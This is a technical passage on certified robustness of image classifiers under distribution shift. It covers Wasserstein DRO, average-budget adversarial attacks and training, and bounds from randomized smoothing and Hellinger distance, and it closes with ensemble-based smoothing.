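Proofs about single inputs imply a bound on average accuracy under a shift, as long as the shift moves most inputs only a short distance. The converse is false. Both facts are easiest to see with the W∞ ball, the ambiguity set in which every example may move by at most $r$. Unless stated otherwise, the moves below change inputs but not labels.

### Adversarial training as a form of DRO

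For a W∞ ball, the worst average loss equals the average of the worst losses on single inputs:

$$\max_{W_\infty(Q,P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\max_{\|x'-X\|\le r}\ell(f(x'),Y)\Big].$$

Every $Q$ in the ball results from moving each example of $P$ by at most $r$, so the loss on an example that started at $x$ is at most the worst loss within $r$ of $x$. Averaging over $P$ shows that the left side is at most the right side. Moving every input to the worst point within $r$ of it gives a distribution in the ball whose average loss equals the right side, so the left side cannot be smaller.

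Kuhn and colleagues prove the equality for any distribution on a closed and bounded set, provided the loss never jumps down at a limit point. This condition ensures that a worst point exists. The 0–1 loss of a network with continuous scores meets it if ties between classes count as errors.

Adversarial training tries to minimize the right side, so it is DRO with a W∞ ball. Staib and Jegelka made this connection in 2017 in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) reports that f-divergence sets do not seem to have as strong a link to adversarial training. This is unsurprising, since reweighting a sample never moves an input.

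*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) uses the equality to defend against tampering with training data. Suppose an attacker alters each training image by up to $r$ so that the model learns the wrong features. Distance is symmetric, so the clean data lie within W∞ distance $r$ of the altered data. Adversarial training on the altered images therefore minimizes an upper bound on the ordinary loss for the clean images, which the developer has never seen.

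In practice the ball is centered on the training sample, not the true distribution. Adversarially trained networks often resist attacks much better on training examples than on new ones, a problem known as robust overfitting. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that Wasserstein DRO has the same problem because it ignores statistical error. The paper's ambiguity set combines a Wasserstein distance for adversarial noise with a Kullback–Leibler divergence for sampling error. With high probability, the loss under attack on new data is then no higher than the training objective.

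### Adversaries with an average budget

The $W_\infty$ ball of radius $r$ allows each input to move by at most $r$. The $W_1$ ball limits only the average distance, and the $W_2$ ball limits only the root-mean-square distance. If no input moves by more than $r$, neither of these can exceed $r$, so both balls contain the $W_\infty$ ball of the same radius. An adversary limited only on average is therefore at least as strong as one with the same limit on every input.

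Suppose a model misclassifies one of ten images, and the other nine lie at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 3.0 from the nearest misclassified point. If the adversary can move each image by at most 0.5, it can flip only the nearest three, leaving 60% accuracy. A $W_1$ budget of 0.5 allows a total movement of 5. Flipping the nearest seven images takes only 4.5, so accuracy falls to 20%. A $W_2$ budget of 0.5 allows squared distances totaling 2.5, which is enough to flip six images and reduce accuracy to 30%.

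The adversary moves fragile images no further than necessary and does not move the misclassified image or the two most robust images. It uses the saved movement to attack images just beyond the reach of an adversary with a fixed limit.

Bai, Jiang and colleagues built an attack of this kind in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023). At each step, the attack moves every image in the direction that raises the loss. Under $W_2$, the length of an image's step is proportional to how steeply the loss rises at that image. The attack then pulls the images back if their combined movement exceeds the budget. Under $W_\infty$, all steps have the same length, and the method becomes ordinary projected gradient descent.

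The attack works well only with a suitable loss. Cross-entropy can be very steep on images the network already misclassifies, so the attack wastes budget on them. Bai and colleagues instead use a loss based on the gap between the true class's score and the highest score of any other class, and set it to zero for misclassified images. They tested leading CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist attacks. The table gives average accuracy under attack, with image distance measured by either the largest change to any colour value or the Euclidean length of the change.

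| Attack | Largest change, budget 8/255 | Euclidean length, budget 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same limit on every image (AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks) | 57.66% | 75.78% |
| $W_2$ budget, cross-entropy | 61.32% | 74.62% |
| $W_2$ budget, lead of the true class | 79.00% | 78.69% |
| $W_2$ budget, lead of the true class, zero for misclassified images | 45.46% | 61.69% |

In theory the $W_2$ adversary is at least as strong as AutoAttack, so the 79.00% only shows that the program searched badly. A better attack might also lower the 45.46%.

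Bai and colleagues also derive a lower estimate of accuracy under attack that takes at most 1.5 seconds to compute for 100 images, compared with 175 to 2,369 seconds for AutoAttack. The formula omits an error term that vanishes only as the attack budget shrinks to zero, so the estimate is not a guaranteed lower bound, although they call such estimates certified bounds. When the change to each image was limited to 8/255, the estimate for some networks was higher than the accuracy measured under attack, which cannot happen with a valid lower bound.

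### Training against the average budget

Bai, He and colleagues later turned their $W_2$ attack into a training method in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2025). The method extends TRADES, which adds to the ordinary loss a penalty for any difference between the predictions on a clean image and on its perturbed copy. It chooses the perturbed copies under a $W_2$ budget instead of a fixed limit. The right step lengths depend on the whole training set and change whenever the network does, so the method estimates them from a random 10% of the images and gives each batch a share of the budget.

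They took five networks that already resisted attacks and fine-tuned them for at most 20 epochs on the original CIFAR-10 training images. The table gives accuracy before and after fine-tuning, with a budget of 8/255 and the best training settings for each network.

| Network and its extra training data | Ordinary accuracy | Same limit on every image | $W_2$ budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, none | 84.9% → 83.7% | 57.1% → 60.0% | 43.0% → 50.5% |
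| 2024, none | 86.5% → 85.4% | 60.1% → 62.1% | 43.8% → 53.4% |
| 2020, additional photographs | 89.5% → 85.9% | 66.4% → 63.4% | 51.0% → 52.1% |
| 2023, 20 million generated images | 92.2% → 88.9% | 70.9% → 68.7% | 53.2% → 58.0% |
| 2023, 20 million generated images (another network) | 92.4% → 91.5% | 70.6% → 69.2% | 52.1% → 55.9% |

Accuracy under the $W_2$ attack rose for all five networks, while ordinary accuracy fell. Resistance to per-input attacks fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points for the three networks with extra training data, although the paper's summary describes it as maintained. The trade looks poor for the 2020 network, which gained about one point under the $W_2$ attack and lost three points or more on both other measures. The gains might be smaller under a different attack, because training and testing used closely related 20-step attacks.

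### From certified accuracy to accuracy under a shift

Unlike attacks and training results, certificates prove worst-case guarantees. Let $(X,Y)$ follow $P$, and let the shift move $X$ to $X'$, so that $(X',Y)$ follows $Q$. Let $D=\|X'-X\|$ be the distance moved.

1. Suppose the model labels $X$ correctly and has a certificate of radius at least $r$ there. If $D\le r$, then $f(X')=f(X)=Y$, so the model is still right after the move.
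2. The model can therefore be wrong on an example counted in $\mathrm{CA}_P(r)$ only if $D>r$. This gives

$$\Pr_Q\big(f(X')=Y\big)\;\ge\;\mathrm{CA}_P(r)-\Pr(D>r).$$

3. If $W_\infty(Q,P)\le r$, no example moves further than $r$, and accuracy under $Q$ is at least $\mathrm{CA}_P(r)$.
4. If the average movement is at most $\varepsilon$, Markov's inequality gives $\Pr(D>r)\le\varepsilon/r$. A larger share of moves longer than $r$ would by itself push the average above $\varepsilon$. Accuracy under $Q$ is then at least

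$$\mathrm{CA}_P(r)-\frac{\varepsilon}{r}.$$

This holds for every $r$, so a developer can use whichever radius gives the best bound. A small $r$ makes $\mathrm{CA}_P(r)$ high but also makes $\varepsilon/r$ large.

Markov's inequality wastes some information, because it gives no credit for certificates with a radius below $r$. An adversary has to spend movement on those inputs too. Counting a correct input with certified radius $\mathrm{CR}(X)$ as the fraction $\min(1,\mathrm{CR}(X)/t)$ gives a stronger bound for any $t>0$:

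$$\Pr_Q\big(f(X')=Y\big)\;\ge\;\frac1t\Big(\int_0^t\mathrm{CA}_P(u)\,du-\varepsilon\Big).$$

The integral is the area under the certified accuracy curve up to $t$, which equals the ACR with each radius capped at $t$. The bound is the dual formula for DRO, applied to the 0–1 loss with penalty coefficient $\gamma=1/t$.

The diffusion-denoised ImageNet classifier with $\sigma=0.5$ certified 64.4% of images at radius 0.5, 52.4% at radius 1 and 34.8% at radius 1.5. Certified accuracy never rises with the radius, so these figures also give a lower limit on the area. For example, the area up to $t=1$ is at least $0.5\times0.644+0.5\times0.524=0.584$.

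| Average movement ε | Markov, $r=0.5$ | Markov, $r=1$ | Markov, $r=1.5$ | Best area bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 54.4% | 47.4% | 31.5% | 54.4% |
| 0.1 | 44.4% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 48.4% |
| 0.2 | 24.4% | 32.4% | 21.5% | 38.4% |
| 0.5 | no guarantee | 2.4% | 1.5% | 17.2% |

These figures treat measured certified accuracy as exact. For one radius fixed in advance and a test set of 500 images, allowing for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality at $\alpha=0.001$ subtracts another 8.3 points, and allowing for false certificates subtracts about 0.1.

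The shifts in the table are small. Brightening every photograph by one level out of 255 moves each one by about 1.52, just beyond the largest radius in the table. An average movement of 0.1 could come from brightening every photograph by a fifteenth of a level, or from moving one photograph in a hundred by 10 and leaving the rest unchanged.

### Moving every input and replacing a few

Average distance is a poor description of a shift in which most inputs barely change and a few change completely. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, use an ambiguity set with two separate limits. The Lévy–Prokhorov set contains every $Q$ for which some transport plan moves at most a share $\rho$ of the mass further than $r$:

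$$\min_{\pi}\;\Pr_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\big(\|z-z'\|>r\big)\le\rho .$$

They prove that every such $Q$ results from moving each example by at most $r$ and then replacing a share $\rho$ of the mass with anything. The intermediate distribution comes from making only the moves of length $r$ or less and leaving the remaining mass where it is. This distribution is within W∞ distance $r$ of $P$. It differs from $Q$ only in the mass left in place, so its total variation distance from $Q$ is at most $\rho$. With $\rho=0$ the set is a W∞ ball, and with $r=0$ it is a total variation ball.

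The decomposition leads directly to a bound on accuracy. After the short moves, accuracy is at least $\mathrm{CA}_P(r)$, provided that these moves keep the labels. Replacing a share $\rho$ of the examples can then turn at most that share from right to wrong, so accuracy under $Q$ is at least

$$\mathrm{CA}_P(r)-\rho .$$

The replacement examples may have any label. Aolaritei and colleagues obtain a bound of the same form for conformal prediction sets.

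The Markov bound is a special case, because a shift with average movement $\varepsilon$ moves at most a share $\varepsilon/r$ of the mass further than $r$. A developer who knows $\rho$ directly can get a far better bound. Model A, from the day and night photograph example, has a certified accuracy of 90% at radius 1. Changing the 90/10 mix to an even one replaces 40% of the mass, so the model's accuracy is at least $90\%-40\%=50\%$, which is exactly its accuracy on the even mix. The bound still holds if an attacker also perturbs every photograph by up to 1. If night photographs are at a distance of 100 from day photographs, the average movement is 40, and the Markov bound at radius 1 gives no guarantee.

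Kuhn and colleagues describe the worst distribution for a version of the set in which one number limits both the distance and the share. The adversary moves every example to the worst point within reach, then moves the examples whose losses are still lowest to the point with the highest loss anywhere. With the 0–1 loss, this turns correct answers into errors, so subtracting $\rho$ is in general unavoidable.

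### From an average bound back to single inputs

Suppose a developer has proved that a model's error rate is at most 10% for every distribution within W∞ distance $r$ of $P$. By the equality for W∞ balls, at least 90% of the probability mass of $P$ lies at inputs where the model is correct and stays correct under every perturbation of size up to $r$, but the bound does not identify those inputs. Two models can satisfy the same bound even if one is fragile on blurred photographs and the other on dark ones.

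A bound $B$ on the average failure rate rules out failure on a particular input only if that input's probability is greater than $B$, because a failure there would then push the average above $B$. Each image in a sample of 500 has a weight of 0.2%, so a bound on the sample's average rules out failure on any of them only if it is below 0.2%. Under the true distribution, a particular photograph has almost no probability, so no useful bound is small enough to rule out failure on it.

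A bound over a $W_1$ or $W_2$ ball of size $\varepsilon$ also implies that a certain share of inputs is robust at radius $\varepsilon$, because these balls contain the $W_\infty$ ball of the same size. Bounds over reweightings or group mixtures do not imply this. Model B, for example, has such a bound but no certificates.

### New labels for the same inputs

Neither certificates nor bounds on how far the distribution moves cover a change in the correct labels. Suppose a website forbids a kind of picture that it used to allow, while the distribution of pictures stays the same. Every certificate for the model that sorts them still holds, but the model now gives a stable wrong answer for each newly forbidden picture. Changing a label has infinite transport cost in the Wasserstein distances used here, so the new joint distribution of pictures and labels lies outside every ball around the old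 one, however large the radius.

The Lévy–Prokhorov bound also applies to relabelled pictures if they are counted as replaced ones, so accuracy falls by at most the share of pictures whose label has changed. To use the bound, the developer needs an upper limit on that share. The developer cannot get this limit from unlabelled pictures, because they look the same under the old labelling rules and the new ones.

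## How smoothing can certify accuracy under a data shift

Converting certified radii to average accuracy requires a separate certificate for every test image. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) bounds the average directly. The paper's classifier adds noise to an input once and returns the base classifier's answer for the noisy input, without a vote. If a shift moves inputs only a little on average, the noisy data before and after the shift overlap heavily, so average accuracy cannot change much.

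### The theorem and its proof

Let $\nu_x$ be the distribution of noisy copies of $x$, and let $a(x,y)$ be the probability that the base classifier $f$ gives the label $y$ to one of them. The average of $a$ over a distribution is the accuracy of the randomized classifier on it. Suppose that a function $\psi$ limits how fast the noise distributions separate as two inputs move apart:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\nu_x,\nu_{x'})\le\psi(\|x-x'\|).$$

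Suppose also that $\psi$ never decreases and is concave, so that each further unit of distance adds no more than the one before. Then for every $Q$ with $W_1(Q,P)\le\varepsilon$,

$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim Q}[a(X,Y)]-\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}[a(X,Y)]\Big|\le\psi(\varepsilon).$$

The proof has three steps:

1. The limit on the Wasserstein distance guarantees a transport plan that pairs each example $(x,y)$ from $P$ with an example $(x',y)$ from $Q$, at an average distance of at most $\varepsilon$. The labels match because changing a label has infinite cost.
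2. For each pair, $a(x,y)$ and $a(x',y)$ are the probabilities of the same event under $\nu_x$ and $\nu_{x'}$. The total variation distance is the most that two distributions can disagree about any event, so the two values differ by at most $\psi(\|x-x'\|)$.
3. Averaging over the pairs, the two accuracies differ by at most the average of $\psi(\|x-x'\|)$. For a concave function, the average of the values is at most the value at the average (Jensen's inequality), which here is at most $\psi(\varepsilon)$.

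The proof does not depend on how $f$ works. All the smoothness comes from the noise, whereas the certificate of Sinha and colleagues requires the loss itself to be smooth.

### A Gaussian example

Take two Gaussian clouds of noise whose centres are a distance $d$ apart. The best way to guess which cloud a point came from is to pick the nearer centre, and this guess is right with probability $\Phi(d/2\sigma)$. The total variation distance is therefore $2\Phi(d/2\sigma)-1$. It is concave in $d$, so it can serve as $\psi$:

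$$\psi(\varepsilon)=2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)-1.$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$, $\Phi(0.25)\approx0.599$ and $\psi\approx0.197$, so accuracy can fall by at most 19.7 percentage points. An adversary who moves half the images by 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged does no better, because the bound for that shift is half of 38.3 points, or 19.1. Doubling $\sigma$ would cut the maximum loss to 9.9 points, but the base classifier would make more mistakes on the noisier images even without a shift.

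Comparing this with the route through per-input certificates requires the accuracy of a single noisy pass. Papers on smoothing rarely publish that figure, but their certified accuracies give a lower bound on it, because a certificate of radius $r$ for the right label implies that the label's vote share is at least $\Phi(r/\sigma)$. *DRF* (Wang, Zhou and Liu, 2024) lists certified accuracies for a noise-trained MNIST classifier with $\sigma=0.5$, including 99.1% at radius 0, 96.9% at 0.5, 89.7% at 1 and 67.5% at 1.5. The full list, in steps of 0.25, implies a single-pass accuracy of at least 97.2%. For $\varepsilon=0.25$ the theorem then guarantees 77.5%. The per-input bound $\mathrm{CA}_P(r)-\varepsilon/r$ gives at best 64.7%, at $r=1$, and the stronger area bound gives 72.2%.

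The same calculation, applied to the certified accuracies of the diffusion-denoised ImageNet classifier with $\sigma=0.5$, gives a single-pass accuracy of at least 62.0%. Both columns are computed as if the published percentages were exact.

| Average movement ε | Majority vote, best area bound | Single noisy pass, Kumar and colleagues' theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 54.4% | 58.1% |
| 0.1 | 48.4% | 54.1% |
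| 0.2 | 38.4% | 46.2% |
| 0.5 | 17.2% | 23.8% |

The columns describe different classifiers. A guarantee for the single pass implies a weaker one for the vote. When the vote is wrong, the true label has at most half the votes, so a single pass is wrong at least half the time. The vote's error rate is therefore at most twice that of the single pass. On MNIST, a guaranteed accuracy of 77.5% for the single pass implies only 55.0% for the vote, compared with 72.2% from certificates. The certificates are the better choice for a developer who wants to keep the majority vote.

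The theorem's bound also doesn't depend on how decisive the vote is. If 99% of an image's noisy copies get the right label, moving the image by 0.25 can lower that share only to 96.6%. The same movement can lower the share by 19.7 points only when the vote is divided, from 59.9% to 40.1%. If every image had a share of 99%, an average movement of 0.25 could lower the average share by at most 12.5 points, and to do so the adversary would have to move about 15% of the images by 1.65 each. A bound that used the individual vote shares could be tighter, but estimating them takes many passes per image.

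### Colour, hue and brightness

Changes in lighting can alter every pixel by a large amount, so Euclidean distance is a poor measure of them. Kumar and colleagues instead describe the change as a transformation $T(x,\theta)$ and measure its parameters $\theta$. They require that applying $\theta_1$ and then $\theta_2$ has the same effect as applying $\theta_1+\theta_2$. The distance between two images is the size of the smallest $\theta$ that turns one into the other, or infinity if no $\theta$ does. The classifier adds its noise to $\theta$, and the same theorem holds.

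For colour shifts, $\theta$ has three components. The transformation multiplies the red values by $2^{\theta_R}$, treats green and blue in the same way, and rescales the image so that its highest value is 1. Doubling red and halving green corresponds to $\theta=(1,-1,0)$, which has length 1.41. If this shift applies to every image, a classifier with $\sigma=10$ loses at most 5.6 percentage points of accuracy.

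At that noise level, which Kumar and colleagues used in one of their main comparisons, one colour channel typically ends up hundreds of times brighter than the next, so the network receives little more than a single channel. Another version of the method deliberately keeps only one channel. It picks the channel at random, scales it to full brightness and blanks the other two. A colour shift then has no effect on what the network receives, so $\psi=0$. On CIFAR-10 this version has a certified accuracy of 87.1% for colour shifts of any size. For hue shifts, the classifier rotates all the colours by a random angle from the full circle, which again gives $\psi=0$, and certified accuracy is 87.9%. Both classifiers are robust because they discard the information that the shift changes.

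For brightness and saturation, the noise is uniform between 0 and $a$ in each parameter, and $\psi(\varepsilon)=\min(\varepsilon/a,1)$. With $a=12$, as in the main comparison, each unit of shift lowers the certified accuracy by 8.3 points. A shift of one unit doubles the mean brightness or saturation before rescaling. Kumar and colleagues prove the additive property only for nonnegative parameters.

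The experiments used ResNet-110 networks trained with various amounts of noise. Certified accuracy was often higher than the measured accuracy of an ordinary network under random shifts of the same size. For small shifts, it was close to the measured accuracy of a noise-trained network. The peer-reviewed version, *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2023), adds experiments on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, with similar trends.

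Computing a certificate for the whole distribution takes about 25 seconds. The program makes 100,000 noisy passes, counts the correct answers, computes a Clopper–Pearson lower bound with 99.9% confidence and subtracts $\psi(\varepsilon)$. Cohen and colleagues use the same number of passes to certify one image. At prediction time, the randomized classifier needs only one pass per input, like an ordinary network.

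The confidence bound assumes independent examples, but the CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 images, so 100,000 test samples must include repeats. This matters little because, at an accuracy of about 88%, the margin for sampling error is 0.3 points with 100,000 independent images and still only about one point with 10,000.

### Attacks with an average budget

When an attacker perturbs images, the average length of the perturbations is an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance between the clean and attacked data. The theorem therefore covers attackers who perturb some images more than others. To test it, Kumar and colleagues compared the certified accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained on noisy images with the accuracy of an undefended network under attack.

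The attack on the undefended network used the Carlini–Wagner method, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. If that perturbation was larger than a chosen threshold, the attacker left the image unchanged and saved the allowed perturbation for other images. Varying the threshold produced a curve of accuracy against average perturbation. The certified accuracy of the randomized classifier was well above this curve. This is strong evidence that the randomized classifier is more robust, because its certified accuracy is a lower bound on its accuracy under attack, while the curve is an upper bound for the undefended network.

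Attacking the randomized classifier is harder because the attacker does not know which noise the classifier will draw. Kumar and colleagues tried 16 perturbation lengths for each image, from 1/8 to 2, and estimated from 100 noisy copies how much each one raised the error rate. The attacker then used the longest perturbation whose increase in error rate per unit of length exceeded a threshold.

### Data meant to be unlearnable

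Some people want to publish images without letting others train models on them. In 2021, Huang and colleagues proposed adding small perturbations to every image so that a network learns the perturbations instead of the content. The network then does well on held-out images from the published set and badly on clean ones. A dishonest seller could use the same method to make a useless classifier look good on the validation data supplied with it.

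Let $P$ be the clean distribution and $Q$ the published one, with an average perturbation of at most $\varepsilon$. The buyer trains a classifier on the published data, adds noise to its inputs and measures its accuracy on published validation images. The theorem guarantees that its accuracy on clean images differs from this measurement by at most $\psi(\varepsilon)$. With $\sigma=0.4$, the noise level in the main experiment, the gap can exceed 19.7 percentage points only if the average perturbation is larger than 0.2.

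The proof requires the published images to be independent of one another, but the original attack adjusts all the perturbations together. Kumar and colleagues therefore prepared the attack on 20,000 images, discarded those, and then perturbed 20,000 training images and 10,000 validation images one by one. The modified attack still worked on undefended networks. With randomization, accuracy on poisoned validation images and on clean test images was similar even for large perturbations, but both were much lower than normal. The theorem limits only the difference between the two accuracies, so poisoning can still make the data less useful, as long as the buyer can see the drop in validation accuracy.

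### What the theorem assumes

The shift must leave labels unchanged, and the chosen transformation must be able to produce it. Rescaling the colours of a daytime photograph cannot turn it into one taken at night, so the distance between the two is infinite under the colour measure. If even 1% of the new images are night photographs, the Wasserstein distance is also infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. As with Lévy–Prokhorov sets, if a share $\rho$ of the data consists of arbitrary replacements, this can be handled by subtracting a further $\rho$ from the bound.

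The user also has to know $\varepsilon$, which the certificate does not provide. An experimenter who creates the shift can measure the distance between each image and its altered copy, but someone who only receives new photographs has no such pairs to compare.

Finally, the guarantee applies to a classifier that may give the same image different labels on different runs. If the correct label has a vote share of 60%, the classifier returns it 60% of the time, so an attacker who can submit the image repeatedly will soon get a wrong answer. Certified accuracy here is an average over both the images and the noise.

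### Worst-case loss over noisy inputs

Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers*, combine noise with the dual formula that Sinha and colleagues use. Let $Q\oplus Z$ be the distribution that results from adding Gaussian noise to inputs from $Q$. They consider every $Q$ for which $W_c(Q\oplus Z,P)\le\varepsilon$, where $c$ is the squared Euclidean distance, and show that the average loss on $Q\oplus Z$ is at most

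$$\gamma\varepsilon+\mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim P}\Big[\max_x\;\mathbb{E}_z\big[\ell(\theta;x+z)-\gamma\,c(x+z,x_0)\big]\Big]$$

for every penalty $\gamma>0$. The adversary chooses one position $x$ for each input, and the loss is an average over the noise around it.

Averaging over noise makes the loss smooth even for ReLU networks, which do not meet the smoothness condition of Sinha and colleagues. If the loss lies between 0 and $M$, the gradient of its noisy average changes at a rate of at most $2M/\sigma^2$, so a large enough penalty gives the inner problem a single peak. In the experiments, however, $\sigma$ was usually 0.1. With $M=1$, the rate could then be as high as 200, far above the penalties, which were between 0.25 and 5. The experiments also used cross-entropy loss, which has no upper limit. The true rate may be much lower than the worst case, but the theory does not guarantee that the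 program found the maximum.

Yang and colleagues also prove that, for the same $\varepsilon$, the worst-case loss over noisy inputs is no higher than the base classifier's worst-case loss. They take this as a sign that smoothing improves robustness. The result follows almost immediately, because the base classifier's adversary can choose any of the noisy distributions. The comparison is also uneven, because $\varepsilon$ has to cover the noise as well as the attack. Noise with $\sigma=0.1$ on a CIFAR-10 image has an average squared length of about 31, far more than a typical attack, so at the same $\varepsilon$ the smoothed classifier's adversary can change the image much less.

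Their training method repeatedly moves each image in the direction that raises the average loss over a few noisy copies, then updates the network on noisy copies of the moved image. Under a 20-step attack with radius 0.92, it reached 66.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 50.4% for TRADES and 48.7% for the adversarial training of Salman and colleagues. These accuracies were measured on test images and are not certified. Standard adversarial training scored only 0.88% in the same comparison, so low that at least this baseline was probably badly configured. On MNIST, where they also computed per-input certificates, their method performed about as well as that of Salman and colleagues.

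### A distributional adversary in training

DRF, the framework of Wang and colleagues, uses a distributional adversary only to train the base classifier. It replaces the fixed radius in Salman and colleagues' attack with a penalty for distance, as in the training loop of Sinha and colleagues, and looks for the $x'$ that maximizes

$$-\log\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[F(x'+z)_y\big]-\gamma\,\|x'-x\|.$$

Some images therefore move further than others. After each batch, the program compares the average distance with a target $\varepsilon$. It lowers $\gamma$ if the average is below the target and raises $\gamma$ if it is above. Wang and colleagues prove that the dual formula still holds for a loss averaged over noise, even when the cost function is infinite for some moves.

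The DRF paper evaluates the trained model with the usual per-input certificates and does not report a bound on accuracy under a shift. The gains on MNIST are small. With $\sigma=1$, DRF raised the average certified radius of Salman and colleagues' method from 1.776 to 1.788. Certified accuracy at radius 2.5 rose from 22.2% to 24.2%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 95.7% to 95.6%. With $\sigma=0.25$, the average certified radius rose only from 0.932 to 0.933. These numbers do not support the paper's description of the improvement as substantial. A developer could still apply the theorem of Kumar and colleagues to such a model after measuring its single-pass accuracy.

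### Hellinger bounds for black-box models

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, need neither noise nor access to the model's internals. They measure the shift by the Hellinger distance $H$, which for a list of possible examples satisfies

$$H(P,Q)^2=1-\sum_z\sqrt{P(z)\,Q(z)}.$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The square roots of the probabilities in a distribution form a vector of length 1, so two distributions are two directions, and the cosine of the angle between them is $1-H^2$. If a model has error rate $e$ under $P$, the bound for the 0–1 loss is equivalent to

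$$\text{error rate under }Q\;\le\;\sin^2\!\Big(\arcsin\sqrt e+\arccos(1-H^2)\Big),$$

provided that the two angles add up to at most 90 degrees.

The bound is exact for model A, which fails on all night photographs. The shift from a 90/10 mix to an even one gives $1-H^2=\sqrt{0.9\times0.5}+\sqrt{0.1\times0.5}\approx0.894$, an angle of 26.6 degrees. Model A's error rate of 10% on the original mix corresponds to 18.4 degrees. The angles add up to 45 degrees, and the squared sine of that sum gives a bound of 50%, which is model A's error rate on the even mix. For model B, which has an error rate of 20% in both groups, the same shift gives a bound of 64%, although its error rate stays at 20%. The bound is higher because it must cover every shift of that size, including one that makes model B's mistakes more common.

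For other bounded losses, the formula uses the mean and variance of the loss, which are easy to estimate from held-out data, so the method works for networks of any size. Weber and colleagues computed bounds with 99% confidence for a large ImageNet network and for language classifiers, and describe the ImageNet bound as the first useful one of its kind. They also randomly changed the class proportions of CIFAR-10 and a set of Yelp reviews 100,000 times. The measured errors stayed within the bounds, usually by a wide margin.

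In another experiment, digits 0 to 4 were green and digits 5 to 9 were red in the training set, and the colours were swapped in the test set. The network learned to rely on colour. For a model that is always right on the original colours, the formula's upper bound on the error is the share of swapped digits, which is the error rate of a model that uses only colour. The measured errors were close to this bound.

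The Hellinger distance is hard to estimate from samples of real data, and Weber and colleagues call this largely an open problem. It is easy to calculate only in special cases, such as when only the class proportions change. Kumar and colleagues object that the Hellinger distance, like total variation distance, reaches its maximum whenever two distributions do not overlap, however close their images are. It is therefore better suited to changes in proportions than to small changes in the images. Adding noise addresses the objection because it makes the two distributions overlap.

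Weber and colleagues compared their Hellinger bound with the certificate of Sinha and colleagues on artificial data drawn from a mixture of Gaussians and shifted by a fixed vector. As the shift grew, the certificate of Sinha and colleagues soon became too loose to be useful, and larger networks made it looser. The Hellinger bound was much tighter and hardly depended on the network. However, unlike photographs, Gaussian data always overlap with the original data after a shift and allow $H$ to be calculated exactly from the length of the shift.

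### Related terms

*Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a per-input defence that certifies a classifier against attacks that move brightness between pixels of an image. It uses the Wasserstein distance between an image and its altered copy, treating brightness as probability mass. The name could also describe the method of Kumar and colleagues, but they measure the distance between whole distributions of images.

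*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2025) defines a loss of the same name, in which the adversary picks a distribution from a permitted family for each example, instead of a single point, and the loss is averaged over that distribution. If the family consists of Gaussians centred within radius $r$ of the example, this describes an attack on a smoothed model. The paper derives bounds on how many training examples such models need. It also gives a general way to turn a randomized classifier into a deterministic one that is equally robust against attacks, which could help users who need the same answer on every run.

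## What ensembles add to each guarantee

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models. Inside a smoothed classifier, an ensemble can increase certified radii, because the average of several models varies less across noisy copies of the input. After a data shift, ensembles are often more accurate than their members, but the gain depends on how often the members make the same mistakes on the new data.

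### Averaging under noise

*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) uses an ensemble as the base classifier. The ensemble consists of $k$ networks trained with the same architecture and method but different random seeds. Every network receives the same noisy copy of the input, and the class with the highest average score across the networks gets one vote. CERTIFY then counts the votes as it would for a single network. The radius theorem holds for any base classifier, so the certificate needs no new proof.

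The benefit comes from the margin, which here means the leading class's score minus a rival's score on one noisy copy. The margin varies from copy to copy, and the network votes for the rival whenever it falls below zero. Let $V$ be the variance of one network's margin and $\zeta$ the correlation between the margins of two networks. The sum of $k$ margins contains $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances of size $\zeta V$, so the variance of their average is

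$$\frac{kV+k(k-1)\zeta V}{k^2}=V\cdot\frac{1+\zeta(k-1)}{k}.$$

The variance falls to $V/k$ if the networks are uncorrelated and does not fall if they are identical. For large $k$, the variance approaches $\zeta V$.

For example, with two classes and a Gaussian margin with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the leading class has a vote share of $\Phi(m/s)$, and the radius formula gives $\sigma m/s$. For $k=10$ and $\zeta=0.5$, the variance falls to $(1+4.5)/10=55\%$ of a single network's and the standard deviation to 74%, so the radius grows by about 35%. If one network gave the leading class 80% of the votes at $\sigma=0.5$, the ensemble gives it 87%, and the radius rises from 0.42 to 0.57. With the same $\zeta$, three networks would increase the radius by 22%, and no number of networks could increase it by more than 41%.

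Averaging also makes wrong answers more stable. If the correct class has only 40% of the votes in this example, its share falls to about 37% with ten networks.

Horváth and colleagues separate the variation in the margin due to the random seed used in training from the variation due to the noise added to the input. Both shrink according to the formula above, each with its own correlation. Once an ensemble is trained, only the noise is still random, so the variation due to noise determines the spread of the votes. The smaller variation due to the seed explains why two ensembles differ less from each other than two single networks do.

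They tested this model of the margin on 50 small networks and 100 images. It fitted very well at $\sigma=0.25$ and less well at $\sigma=1$, where the noise is too strong for its effect on the scores to be roughly linear. A poor fit cannot invalidate a certificate, because CERTIFY counts the actual votes.

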